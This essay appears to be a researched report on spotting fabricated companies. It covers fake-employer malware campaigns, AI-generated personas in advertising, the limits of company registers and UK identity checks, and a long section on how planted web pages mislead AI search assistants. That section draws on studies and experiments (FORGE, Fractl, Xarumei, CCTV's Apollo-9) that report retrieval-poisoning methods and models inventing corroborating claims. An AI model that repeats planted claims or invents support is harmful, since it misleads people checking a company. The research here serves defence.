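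A public code repository suggests that a company is doing technical work, and building one from nothing used to take programmers months. Copying someone else's took minutes, but searching for a distinctive line of code could reveal the source. That search is less useful now that AI can rewrite the copied code or produce a new project. Dates in a project's history are weak evidence because developers can set them on their own machines. Bug reports and contributions from outsiders with long records elsewhere are better evidence because they take other people's time.

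Silent Push, another security firm, found a variant aimed at job seekers. Its report *Contagious Interview (DPRK) Launches a New Campaign Creating Three Front Companies to Deliver a Trio of Malware* (2025) linked three cryptocurrency consultancies, BlockNovas, Angeloper Agency and SoftGlide, to North Korean hackers who infected applicants' computers during hiring. Some of the staff pictures were AI-generated. BlockNovas claimed more than 12 years in business, but its registration supported only about one. An applicant could have spotted this in a few minutes, but applicants expect employers to check them and rarely think to check an employer. The FBI seized the BlockNovas domain in April 2025.

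### Real companies with invented people

A company that uses fake people can still be real. Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online in the United States, is a large example. EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* gives its revenue as $401 million in 2025, with $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Medvi does the marketing and leaves prescribing, pharmacy work and delivery to partners. The New York Times, which profiled the company in April 2026, said it had seen financial records to verify revenue and profits.

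The same profile, as quoted in Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales*, noted that Medvi's first website had models who looked AI-generated and before-and-after photographs with the faces changed. A row of newspaper logos suggested press coverage, but Medvi had only advertised in those outlets. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, searched Meta's ad library for the company's name and found more than 5,000 active advertisements, many of them under the names of apparently invented doctors. One of these, "Dr. Robert Whitworth", had a Montana address that does not seem to exist.

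Medvi's founder, Matthew Gallagher, told Business Insider that perhaps 30% of the company's advertising came through affiliates, outside marketers paid to send it customers. He said company policy required affiliates to disclose AI portrayals of doctors or avoid them, and that Medvi worked to remove advertisements that broke the rule. On social media he compared the images to stock photographs. The site had a small-print notice that people in advertisements might be actors or AI portraying doctors.

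A warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), dated 20 February 2026, concerned drug claims, not the fake doctors. The agency objected to wording that implied Medvi made the drugs itself and that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports that the agency sent 30 letters to telehealth companies that day over misleading claims about such drugs. Medvi said that the website in question belonged to an affiliate and that it had never received a letter, though Buntz points out that the FDA had addressed the letter to Medvi's own legal entity.

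Smaller firms do the same. Juul (2026) reports in *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* that TjekDet repeatedly found legitimate Danish companies whose Facebook advertisements used AI-generated people and invented customer stories. TjekDet showed three examples to the Danish consumer council, which judged all three misleading. The companies replied that outside agencies had made the advertisements. That may well be true, and it suggests how a real business can end up advertising with invented customers without its owner paying much attention.

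An AI-made image is therefore poor evidence that a company is fake. In the marketplace with 10,000 applicants, 200 are fake. If, for illustration, 60% of the fakes and 20% of the real firms had AI-made people somewhere in their marketing, a checker who rejected every applicant with such images would turn away 1,960 real firms to stop 120 fakes. Only about 6% of the rejected applicants would be fake, even though such images are three times as common among fakes.

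The significance of a generated image depends on what the company claims it shows. A company that uses a generated picture of a model holding a coffee cup is claiming very little. A generated portrait labelled as the finance director may represent a real person who disliked being photographed, and a phone call can settle whether that person exists. If no such person exists, the company has lied about who runs it, and few honest firms have a reason to do that. Suppose that 30% of the fakes and 0.5% of the real firms in the marketplace have an invented executive. Then 60 fakes and 49 real firms do, so more than half of the companies caught this way are fake. The checker therefore learns more by finding out whether the person exists than by finding out how the picture was made.

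### Which clues will last

Investigators still catch many fabricated companies through technical traces. Nearly every trace has an honest explanation, and some will disappear as the tools improve.

| Clue | What it can reveal | Honest explanation | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover notes or template text in the code | Hasty or bulk production | Honest firms use the same website builders | Likely to fade first |
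| Identical files on several sites | A common operator | A shared agency or purchased template | Fades as tools build each site afresh |
| Shared hosting | Possibly a common operator | Many unrelated sites use the same server | Already weak alone |
| Phone number that belongs to another business | An invented contact | A recycled number or an old listing | Weakens, since new numbers are cheap |
| New domain | A site younger than the firm's claimed history | A start-up or a change of name | Weakens slowly, since old domains are for sale |
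| Archived pages | What a site displayed in the past | The archive may have missed the site | Lasts longest |

Fabricators who are careless leave traces of how a site was built. Netcraft looks for to-do lists and emojis in a site's code, and one site that Malwarebytes examined still had the word "boilerplate" in the name of a paid plan. The next version of a website builder may remove such traces automatically. Even today, a page without them is very weak evidence that a company is real. Published cases probably overstate how useful these traces are, because fabricators who removed them are less likely to appear in those cases.

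Links between sites should remain useful as evidence for longer, because they come from running many fakes at once. Casey Frechette, a journalism professor who examined the South Florida Standard for The Florida Trib, found that it shared source code with two other news sites, and that the code contained links to Chapin's firm. He was 99% confident that one operator managed all three. Malwarebytes connected the 100 sites it found through identical files and closely related developer email addresses. A fabricator can have AI write different code for every site, but separate email addresses, payment accounts and advertising accounts take work to maintain, and sharing them keeps a large operation cheap. This evidence is mostly available to security firms, payment companies and platforms that see thousands of sites. A buyer looking at a single supplier usually can't see it, and a fake made for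 one victim may not be linked to any other sites.

A domain's age, like a company's registration date, can contradict what a firm says about its history, for example when a firm claiming "30 years online" has a domain registered three weeks ago. But an old domain doesn't prove that the firm is old, because the firm may have bought it last month.

Archived pages can show when a website was running and what it said, because an outside organisation made the copies at the time. Chapin described his news project as a six-month experiment, but copies in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, showed that one of the sites had been running in 2023. The archive also preserved the South Florida Standard's pages after the site's administrators had removed the staff biographies and taken it offline. A fabricator cannot backdate a company's pages to 2019 in the archive, but one who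 starts today can have a four-year archived history by 2030. Keeping a generated website online until then costs little more than the annual domain fee.

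## How AI assistants judge companies, and how planted pages mislead them

A fabricated website can mislead people who never open it, because an AI assistant may read it and repeat its claims, as Google's AI Overview did with Brownsville. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity draw on what a language model learned in training and what a web search finds when somebody asks a question. Training data contains little about most small or new companies, so answers about them depend mainly on the search.

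### From question to answer

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns candidate pages.
3. Ranking and filtering software selects a few of them.
4. The language model receives the selected text along with the question and writes an answer, usually with links.

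Rijo (2026) reports in *Brands named in ChatGPT's own query win mentions 33x more often* that only 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages were cited.

A planted page enters at the second step. Its publisher doesn't need access to the model, only a place in the search results for a relevant question. The model then reads the page alongside genuine ones. Someone looking at ordinary search results might notice that they consist of two blogs and a forum, but an assistant combines them into a smooth paragraph, which makes this harder to notice.

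Planting is easiest on topics that few other pages cover. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) call these topics "data voids" in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They found or created 56 of them, published one page for each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page turned up in 31% of answers, and in 42% when it was on an established domain or on a new one that the researchers had manually submitted to search engines. Only about a quarter of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning about it. Sceptically worded questions helped slightly. The study did not test company checks, but a search for a newly invented company name would find almost no competing pages.

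A planted page can mislead AI assistants quickly. The blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. That speed suggests they found the page through live search, not in training data as the post's title implies, because training a new model takes far longer.

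### Seeding for sale

Companies now sell the planting of pages to influence AI answers as a service. The trade's term, generative engine optimisation (GEO), covers any technique for getting content into AI answers, including honest ones such as writing clearer product pages. On 15 March 2026 China Central Television exposed the dishonest kind in its annual consumer rights broadcast. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider working with the broadcaster bought a program called Liqing on an ordinary e-commerce site and used it to invent a smartwatch, the Apollo-9. The insider published AI-written reviews by fictional customers and experts. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several others were too. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) reports that GEO firms claimed they could place a client's products prominently in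 AI answers for a fee.

A television demonstration shows that seeding can work, but not how often. In a more systematic test, Liu and colleagues posted about an invented research concept on public sites that assistants often cite, and 8 of 10 assistants cited the posts within a week. They also paid a vendor $14 to promote another invented topic. The vendor put up 13 posts on five sites in 28 minutes, and one assistant cited a post within an hour.

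In the same experiments, forty posts on the researchers' own WordPress site received no citations in a week, which suggests that the choice of site matters more than the number of posts. Southern (2026) notes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that the tools did not cite most of the other invented topics.

The sellers face some legal risk. OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026) describes a Hangzhou court case against two companies whose AI tools wrote fake promotional posts for a social media platform. The court ruled that this was unfair competition, ordered the companies to stop, and awarded 100,000 yuan in damages.

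### What a model does with planted pages

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) studied the last step on its own. For their benchmark, FORGE, they took 225 products in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants, and saved ten real search results for each. They then replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one, left the rest of the text alone, and asked 12 models for recommendations. With unaltered pages, none of the 275 answers named an invented brand.

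With three altered pages, the fake brand appeared in 43% of answers on average, ranging from 13% for Gemini 3 Flash to 74% for Ministral-3R, a small model. When it appeared, it ranked first more than half the time. Larger models were not reliably safer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake brand about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Rates varied widely by product type, averaging 82% for restaurants and 23% for phones and computers. Models resisted best in categories where, without search, they largely agreed on which real brands to recommend. Knowing the market seems to protect them, so they may be easier to mislead about a firm that no model has heard of.

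A single altered page could get the fake into an answer, but usually only if it was the top result. In that position it succeeded in 2% to 27% of answers, depending on the model, while in any lower position the average was 1% to 4%. Luo and Chen ran these single-page tests on six open-weight models (which anyone can download) and only on digital products. Those were among the hardest categories to fake, so 27% is probably not the maximum. Altering more pages raised the rate, which for Ministral-3R went from 27% with one page to 64% with three and 98% with all ten.

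The top position is also fairly easy to reach. In the saved results, more than half of the first-ranked pages were on forums, blogs and similar sites where anyone with an account can post.

Some models added claims that appeared on none of the altered pages. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, described a fake brand of screen protector as frequently recommended in technical communities. A checker reading that answer would see apparent corroboration that had no source.

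Reasoning, the intermediate text that many models write before answering, did not help on average. When Luo and Chen switched it off in two open-weight models, the share of answers that included the fake fell from 57% to 39% in one and from 80% to 72% in the other. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the shares for the same two models were 46% and 73% in the main experiment, which also had reasoning on. However, models typically wrote about six times as much reasoning when they mentioned the fake and rejected it as when they recommended it.

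### Four defences and what they cost

Luo and Chen then tried four defences against the three altered pages.

| Defence | Effect on the fake brand | Cost to real brands |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands without several independent sources | Appeared in 53% of answers, up from 43% | No figure |
| Keep only brands that the model also names without searching | Removed in about 95% of cases | Lost 68% of real recommendations |
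| Keep only brands found on at least four of the ten pages | Removed in 90% of cases | Lost 63% of real recommendations |
| Show the model editorial pages first, shops next, and sites open to anyone last | Appeared in 42% of answers, down from 50% | Dropped none |

The second and fourth rows cover only the six open-weight models, which is why the last row starts from 50%.

The page-counting filter works only because its threshold is one higher than the number of planted pages. When Luo and Chen lowered the threshold to three, the filter caught 2% of the fakes and still threw out 49% of the real recommendations. Planting a fourth page would beat the stricter version too, and would cost about a dollar at the vendor's price in the Liu experiment.

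Reordering the pages helped all six models slightly. It might help more in practice, because FORGE altered the top three pages whatever site they were on, including newspapers and brands' own websites, where a seeder could not normally post. If a seeder could post only on forums and blogs, reordering would put all their pages at the bottom. FORGE did not test this; it is an inference from the study's design.

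### One invented company among five real ones

Fractl's *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026) comes closer to the question of whether a company exists. Fractl is a marketing agency with a commercial interest in the subject, since the research supports tools it builds and sells. It published its data files and a log of its corrections.

Fractl gave nine models six search results about providers of a kind of product, such as customer-management software. Five results were about real competitors. The sixth was about either a smaller real company, such as Attio or pCloud, or one that Fractl had invented minutes earlier, such as Vantreno. Fractl varied the sixth result's position, how favourable it was, and the models' instructions across 6,048 runs.

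| Model | Recommended the invented company when told it "may use" the results | Same, when told to recommend only providers it was confident exist |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 94–100% | 78% |
| GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94–100% | 0–4% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56–65% | 0–4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31% | 0–4% |

In the other 69% of its answers under the permissive instruction, Fable 5 left the invented company off the list and explained why. Among the models with clear rankings, a glowing review made all but Fable 5 and gpt-oss more likely to move a company up from last place, and gpt-oss mostly kept whatever order it received. Fable 5 wrote that the praise came from one review-style result and not from independent sources.

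With one added sentence, eight of the nine models almost stopped recommending the fake company. The newest models still recommended the real small companies 96–100% of the time, but the mid-range models also became less likely to recommend obscure real firms.

The models could not run another search, so they presumably relied on memory to judge whether a company existed. Fractl's other results make this plausible. In a separate test without search results, Claude Haiku recognised most of the companies it was asked about, even rarely mentioned ones, and recognised none of 12 invented names in 48 attempts. But a model has no memory of a company that opened after the model's training ended, so it would have trouble telling an honest two-month-old startup from Vantreno.

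The wider problem persists in newer models. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a November test in which nine models made 6,156 shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did.

### Invented brands on the live web

Both FORGE and Fractl gave the models prepared pages. Other testers have published invented brands on the open web, which is more realistic but harder to control.

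*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes an experiment for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. Makosiewicz invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei, built its website in about an hour, and asked eight AI products 56 leading questions. At first, Gemini and Google's AI Mode often refused to treat the company as real. Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ to the site and planted three conflicting stories elsewhere: a blog post, a Reddit session with a supposed insider, and a fake investigation on the publishing site Medium.

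The fake investigation misled the assistants most. It debunked some obvious lies and then introduced new ones, including a founder named Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland. Gemini and AI Mode stopped expressing doubt and repeated the new lies. Gemini and Perplexity gave planted misinformation in 37–39% of their answers, while two versions of ChatGPT did so in under 7%, mostly because they cited the official answers. Claude kept replying that the brand did not exist, but it never read the site.

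Search Engine Journal criticized the test because nothing about an invented company is true, so the models were not choosing between truth and lies. The objection is stronger for company verification, because ChatGPT did well by trusting the company's own website. A bank that did the same with a fake applicant would have failed to detect the fake.

In April 2026 the trade publication Search Engine Land published a similar test by SE Ranking, a search-marketing firm. According to Searchless's summary, *Can a Fake Brand Win in AI Search?*, the testers began publishing content about a fictional brand in March and tracked five AI systems for a month. Another summary, *The Experiment That Proved AI visibility Search Rewards Availability Over Truth* (2026), reports that the brand dominated AI citations within 30 days despite established competitors. Search Engine Land's *What 4 AI search experiments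 reveal about attribution and buying decisions* describes a smaller test, in which the website of a fake landscaping business published a list of the best landscapers in Melbourne. The list appeared in AI answers within two weeks.

### Why scepticism helped in one test and hurt in another

In Fractl's test, a sceptical instruction almost eliminated the invented company from the answers. In FORGE, a sceptical instruction made the average result worse and raised the failure rate from 48% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 40% to 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Model generation is unlikely to explain the difference, because the instruction in Fractl's test also worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which were not the newest models.

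Luo and Chen say the instruction drew the models' attention to a name they would otherwise have overlooked. Two differences in design suggest other explanations, though both are inferences.

The instructions set different tests. FORGE's was to check whether several independent sources supported a brand. The fake was on three pages at three addresses, all at the top of the results, so it passed on the evidence the model had. Many real brands did not, since nearly half of the real recommendations were on fewer than three pages. A model that followed the instruction could therefore have preferred the fake. Fractl's instruction was to check whether a brand existed, and its fake had only one page.

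The two studies also scored answers differently. FORGE counted any answer that named the fake brand, whereas Fractl counted only answers that recommended it. In Fractl's sceptical runs, most models mentioned the invented company in a warning instead of leaving it out, and FORGE would have counted those warnings as successes for the fake. Luo and Chen checked for this in FORGE's main experiment and found that practically every mention was a genuine endorsement, but the models in that experiment had not been asked to be sceptical. Some of the apparent harm may therefore come from models naming the fake to warn about it.

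The studies also differ in language and subject, since one covers Chinese consumer goods and the other mostly business software. A test that ran both instructions with one and then three planted pages, and scored warnings separately, would do much to settle the question. Until then, it is safer to ask an assistant whether it can establish that a company exists than whether several sources support this.

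### From shopping advice to due diligence

Almost all of this evidence concerns recommendations. Checking a particular company is a different task, and in some ways a harder one, because the checker has to search by name. An invented name is likely to be a data void, with no famous rivals to crowd out the fake. The search may return only the firm's website, social media pages and press releases, all written by the same person. The nearest equivalent in FORGE is the test with all ten pages altered, where the fake appeared in 44% to 100% of answers.

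In other ways it is easier. A shopping assistant that discards 63% of real brands is useless, but a lender could use the same filter to decide which applicants need a closer look. That would take staff time but wouldn't turn anyone away. A due diligence assistant could also run many searches, compare dates, and look up official records. The models in FORGE and Fractl had no chance to do any of these, so their error rates don't show whether such a system would make more or fewer mistakes.

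An assistant's failure to find a company is also weak evidence that the company is fake. Seer Interactive's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* covers 28,123 answers to questions about Seer, a real marketing agency. If assistants so often decline to answer questions about an established firm, their failure to answer questions about a new one is very weak evidence against it.

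### Counting origins

A sensible rule for reading an assistant's answer is to count independent origins, not pages. An independent origin is a person or organisation that learned the fact for itself and does not answer to the company. The checker opens each cited link, asks how its author could have known the fact, and traces copied claims to their source. Ten articles based on one press release have one origin, the company. A claim that appears in the answer but on none of the linked pages has no origin.

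No experiment has tested this rule directly, but two results support it. Page counts failed in FORGE as soon as the threshold matched the number of planted pages, and ordering pages by who could publish on them helped every model without losing real brands. The rule also follows from the problem of correlated signals, because pages by the same author will all be wrong together.

Pages that contradict each other can still come from the same source. Makosiewicz wrote or generated all four accounts of Xarumei, but they disagreed about the company's location and number of employees, and the Medium article gained credibility by attacking the others. The 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought were spread over five sites, where a reader would have had little reason to suspect a single customer. A checker who cannot find out where a page got its information should therefore treat it as coming from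 the company.

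## What a company register proves

Most of the information in a company register entry comes from whoever set up the company or from the company's later filings. This makes the register a less independent source than it looks, although a public body keeps it and nobody can get into it just by publishing a web page that ranks well in search results.

### What happens at incorporation

To form a company in the United Kingdom, the founders send Companies House a proposed name, a registered office (an address for official letters), a statement of share capital, internal rules, and details of the directors, the shareholders and anyone who will control the company. The rules can be a standard set, and the capital can be a single pound. The registrar checks that the application is complete and the name is available, then issues a certificate with a number and a date. In the United States, the states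 keep the registers, and some require less information. A founder can form a Delaware LLC without naming any owner or manager in the public filing.

According to Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025), a company's owners get limited liability, which protects their personal assets if the company fails, and in return the company's details go on an open register.

A certificate of incorporation creates the company. From that date it is a legal person that can sign contracts, own property, hold a bank account and sue. The register is close to the best possible evidence that a company legally exists, because there is no company until the registrar enters it. The registrar also knows first-hand when a company ceased to exist and when each document arrived, but depends on what the company files for nearly everything else.

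| Item in a UK entry | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Name, number, date of incorporation | The registrar's own act | The company exists in law, and since when |
| Filing dates | The registrar's own record | When a document arrived, whatever its contents |
| Registered office | The company | Where official letters go; perhaps nothing else happens there |
| Directors | The company, with an identity check since November 2025 | A real person holds the post |
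| People with significant control (the UK term for registered beneficial owners) | The company, with an identity check since November 2025 | A real person is on record as controlling the company |
| Accounts | The company, sometimes with an auditor | What the company reports about its finances |

For most of its history, Companies House recorded such statements without verifying them. Kevin Brewer, who ran a company-formation business, tried to demonstrate this by registering two companies with false data, using the personal information of ministers who had been responsible for Companies House. Tax Research UK's *Companies House is a national disgrace* (2018) reports that he was fined, in what officials thought was the country's first conviction for false company information. The register has also listed Jesus Christ and Darth Vader as directors, according to *Fixing Companies House's identity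 crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), an article by the British anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption.

False accounts have got onto the register as easily as false names. Tax Policy Associates, a British non-profit that investigates tax and company fraud, wrote a program to search filed accounts and found a company claiming assets of £100 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Another search took three minutes to find sixteen "banks" with fake assets. Those filings were crude, but a supposed mining giant filed 128 pages of detailed accounts, with £4 billion of claimed revenue and an invented auditor. A reader might well trust those pages more on a government website than on the company's own.

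An entry also doesn't always come from the company it describes. In March 2026, Tax Policy Associates reported that a flaw in the Companies House website had for five months let unauthorised users into the private dashboard of any of five million companies. An attacker could have changed a company's directors or filed accounts in its name.

### Thousands of requests for an anonymous company

Many founders never deal with a registrar. They pay a firm called a corporate service provider to form the company and file the paperwork. International anti-money-laundering standards require that authorities be able to find the beneficial owner of any company. If the registrar doesn't ask for proof of identity, the provider is usually the only other party that could.

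In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the providers that set up companies checked their customers' identity. Around 2010 and 2011, the three political scientists used Google searches to list 3,773 providers in 182 countries and sent them 7,466 emails from 21 fictitious consultants. Each consultant wanted a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential, and nearly all asked what it would cost and which identity documents the provider needed.

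The researchers then assigned different versions of the email at random, so differences in the average response can be put down to the wording. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In another, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In a third, the consultant lived in Saudi Arabia and advised Muslim charities, which was meant to match official warning signs for terrorist financing. Other versions cited the international rules, mentioned penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

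A reply counted as fully compliant if the provider wanted a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as partly compliant if the provider would accept a plain copy or weaker proof. Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. One American provider wrote, "All that you need to do is to provide the name you want."

A customer had to approach about 12 providers in the international sample, and about 11 in the US sample, to get an offer of an untraceable company, if silence counts as a refusal. This gives the silent firms too much credit, because the vast majority also ignored a harmless enquiry the researchers sent later. Of the providers that replied, 41.5% in the US sample and 16.5% in the international sample required no documents. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the US sample met the full standard.

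Providers in tax havens were more compliant than those in rich countries. A customer would have needed to try more than 25 of them, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article by Allred, Findley and colleagues using data from 1,639 firms, also found providers in OECD countries significantly less compliant than those in developing countries. Providers in several countries that license and inspect them had near-perfect records, so the poor results were not inevitable.

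| Email version, international sample | Sent | No reply | Offered a company without documents | Asked for certified identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 425 | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Mentions penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| Offers extra payment | 381 | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% |

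Suspicious customers got fewer replies, but the providers that answered them were not stricter. Of the 199 providers that replied to the corruption email, 38 (19%) asked for no documents, compared with 16% of those that replied to the baseline email. Mentioning penalties didn't produce more requests for certified documents. The effect of offering a premium is less clear than the study's summary suggests, because providers offered one were less likely to insist on certified documents but also less likely to offer a company without asking for any documents.

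The emails tested only what providers offered to do, and some might have asked for a passport before filing anything. Still, a customer with an openly dubious story could find a willing provider by email in an afternoon.

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. Offers without documents rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two lists of providers differed, and some large firms had closed in between, so the small deterioration may not reflect a real change. Still, a decade of new ownership laws had produced no visible improvement.

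In a related experiment, the researchers formed 12 shell companies and asked banks for accounts. They chose places that suggested different risks, including the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found that banks hardly distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies. The size of the deposit on offer also made little difference, which led the researchers to suspect that banks were following routines rather than weighing each customer.

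### Identity verification in the United Kingdom

*Global Shell Games* dismissed registries as passive archives with little capacity or desire to change. It identified only Jersey's as holding information on beneficial owners. The UK later began publishing owners' names, at first without asking for proof. Since 18 November 2025, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has required the people who run and control British companies to prove who they are.

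Companies House (2025) sets out two steps in its enforcement policy. A person first passes an identity check and receives a personal code. The code then goes to Companies House with a statement that links the verified person to a particular role in a particular company. People can complete the identity check through GOV.UK One Login, the government's free online identity service, or through an authorised agent such as an accountant.

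The deadline depends on the person's role. Directors must verify their identity before their company can be formed or before an existing company can appoint them. A new person with significant control has 14 days. Existing directors had to verify by the date of their company's next confirmation statement, the yearly filing that confirms its details are up to date, so the last of these deadlines fell in November 2026. Existing owners who are not directors had a 14-day window starting on the first day of their birth month.

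The agent route returns some of the verification work to the trade tested in the shell-company experiment, where British providers were among the poor performers in the first round. Transparency International UK has called on Companies House, anti-money-laundering regulators and the police to crack down on rogue formation agents. A register entry shows that a director is verified, but the quality of that verification depends on who did it.

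*Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports that after a year, around 90% of live companies had complied and Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments. An appointment is one person's role in one company, so the number of people is smaller. The checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. More precisely, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement by 11 November, and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026). The register has roughly five million live companies, so that 11.4% is more than half a million.

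Spotlight on Corruption had published worse figures in June. From November 2025 to May 2026 Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance, equal in number to almost a fifth of registered companies, and in May 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default. The group argued that the letters would be meaningless without strong enforcement, and noted that fines reach only £2,000 in the worst cases. Its figures come from the middle of the transition and include people who were just late, so they are consistent with the better results in November.

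Neither set of figures measures fraud. If 2% of companies were fake, as in the earlier marketplace example, the register could reach 90% compliance whether all of the fakes were verified or none were, because honest directors would account for nearly all of the 90%.

The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes the first prosecutions over identity verification by the agency, which investigates company misconduct for the government. In September 2026 a London court fined three directors of two companies £80, £166 and £307, plus costs and surcharges. Two had gone on acting as directors while unverified, and both completed the check before the hearing. The third had verified on time but let a fellow director carry on unverified. All three were identifiable people with an address for the summons. When a director is invented, there is no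 person to identify and no address for a summons, so striking the company off is the more useful sanction.

A better place to look for false identities is among companies with overdue filings. A company cannot submit its confirmation statement until every director has verified their identity, so a company with an invented director should miss the deadline. *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, an analysis by the software company Shareflo, searched more than three million active private companies for this pattern. It found 52,397 that were well overdue on 1 September 2026 but had not been similarly late a year before. By 19 September, 13,401 of them had caught up. Of the rest, 33,675 had at least one director with no sign of verification anywhere on the register.

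That is about 1% of the companies Shareflo examined. They are not necessarily frauds, because directors also die, move abroad, ignore letters or abandon a failed business. The method would also miss a company whose director passed the identity check using someone else's identity. But the group is small enough to investigate, unlike the whole register.

### What a verified director still does not show

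Identity verification makes it harder to appoint a fictitious person, so the natural response for fraudsters is to appoint a real one. In February 2025, nine months before the checks became compulsory, Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) predicted a surge in real people lending their names to companies they do not control.

One of these recruits, Donna, appeared repeatedly in company records as a director, usually for a few months before a resident of the Philippines took over. Matching software linked Donna to nine past appointments with certainty and identified 14 more as possible matches. On Facebook, Donna told friends about an offer of £450 a time, up to four times, and dozens of people asked for details. One of them, Kelly, became a director of several companies a few weeks later.

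The companies were part of a tax fraud that splits a workforce among thousands of tiny firms, each claiming incentives meant for small employers. Tax Policy Associates thought it unlikely that either woman knew about the fraud. But both had ticked a box falsely declaring that they controlled the companies, and both would have passed an identity check.

The fraud specialist Graham Barrow told The Times that, by the time the checks began, recruits could get £500 to become a "ghost director", according to Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*. He had already seen a significant increase in British people fronting companies that others controlled from abroad. That is one expert's impression, and nobody seems to have published a count since.

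A fee of £500 per fake would be a serious obstacle, close to the extra cost that removed the profit in the earlier example. But one recruit can front many companies, and at twenty companies each, the cost falls to £25 a company. *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies*, a British government notice, describes a director whom a firm paid to enable a scheme that undermined insolvency law. He made inadequate attempts to find out what the companies had been doing or where millions of pounds of assets had gone. Nearly all of the 12 companies examined in the ban had traded and filed accounts before they got into difficulty, so someone checking one of them would have found a real company with a real director. The number of other posts he held was unusual, and software that links register entries can reveal it.

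Some roles are also still exempt. The government notice *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* lists limited partnerships, companies that act as directors of other companies, and officers of companies that control other companies among those to be checked later. So a verified person may be several layers away from the company a checker is looking at. The checks also didn't yet cover people who file documents on a company's behalf. In *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026), Companies House promised to start checking them no earlier than November 2026.

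Even a complete system of identity checks would not establish whether a company operates or whether its claims are true. A verified director can register a company at a rented address, describe it as a shipping group and file accounts for a fleet that doesn't exist. The threat of punishment for false accounts should deter a verified director with a career and a house more than one recruited on Facebook for £500. A fabricator who passes the check with a forged or stolen passport, a problem banks know well, escapes that threat.

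Once every company on the register must have a verified director, the likelihood ratio for having one moves towards 1, so it does less to help checkers distinguish real companies from fake ones. This happens even if the policy works, because its benefit comes from keeping fakes off the register. A missing verification will then be the informative sign. Companies House plans to add notes to the public register where people have missed the legal deadline, which would let a supplier or lender see it.

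### The United States drops owner reporting

American policy has moved the other way. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. FinCEN kept the reports in a database open to the authorities and financial institutions but closed to the public. An implementing rule covered about 32.6 million companies, and FinCEN had received about 10 million reports by December 2024, when court injunctions were disrupting the scheme.

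In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the beneficial ownership reporting rule against domestic companies and then exempted them on an interim basis. A final rule, effective on 14 August 2026, made the exemption permanent. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report. Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) cites FinCEN's estimate that there are about 28,000 of them. Their reports leave out American owners, so a foreign company owned entirely by Americans files a report that names no owner, as Fox Rothschild's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* explains.

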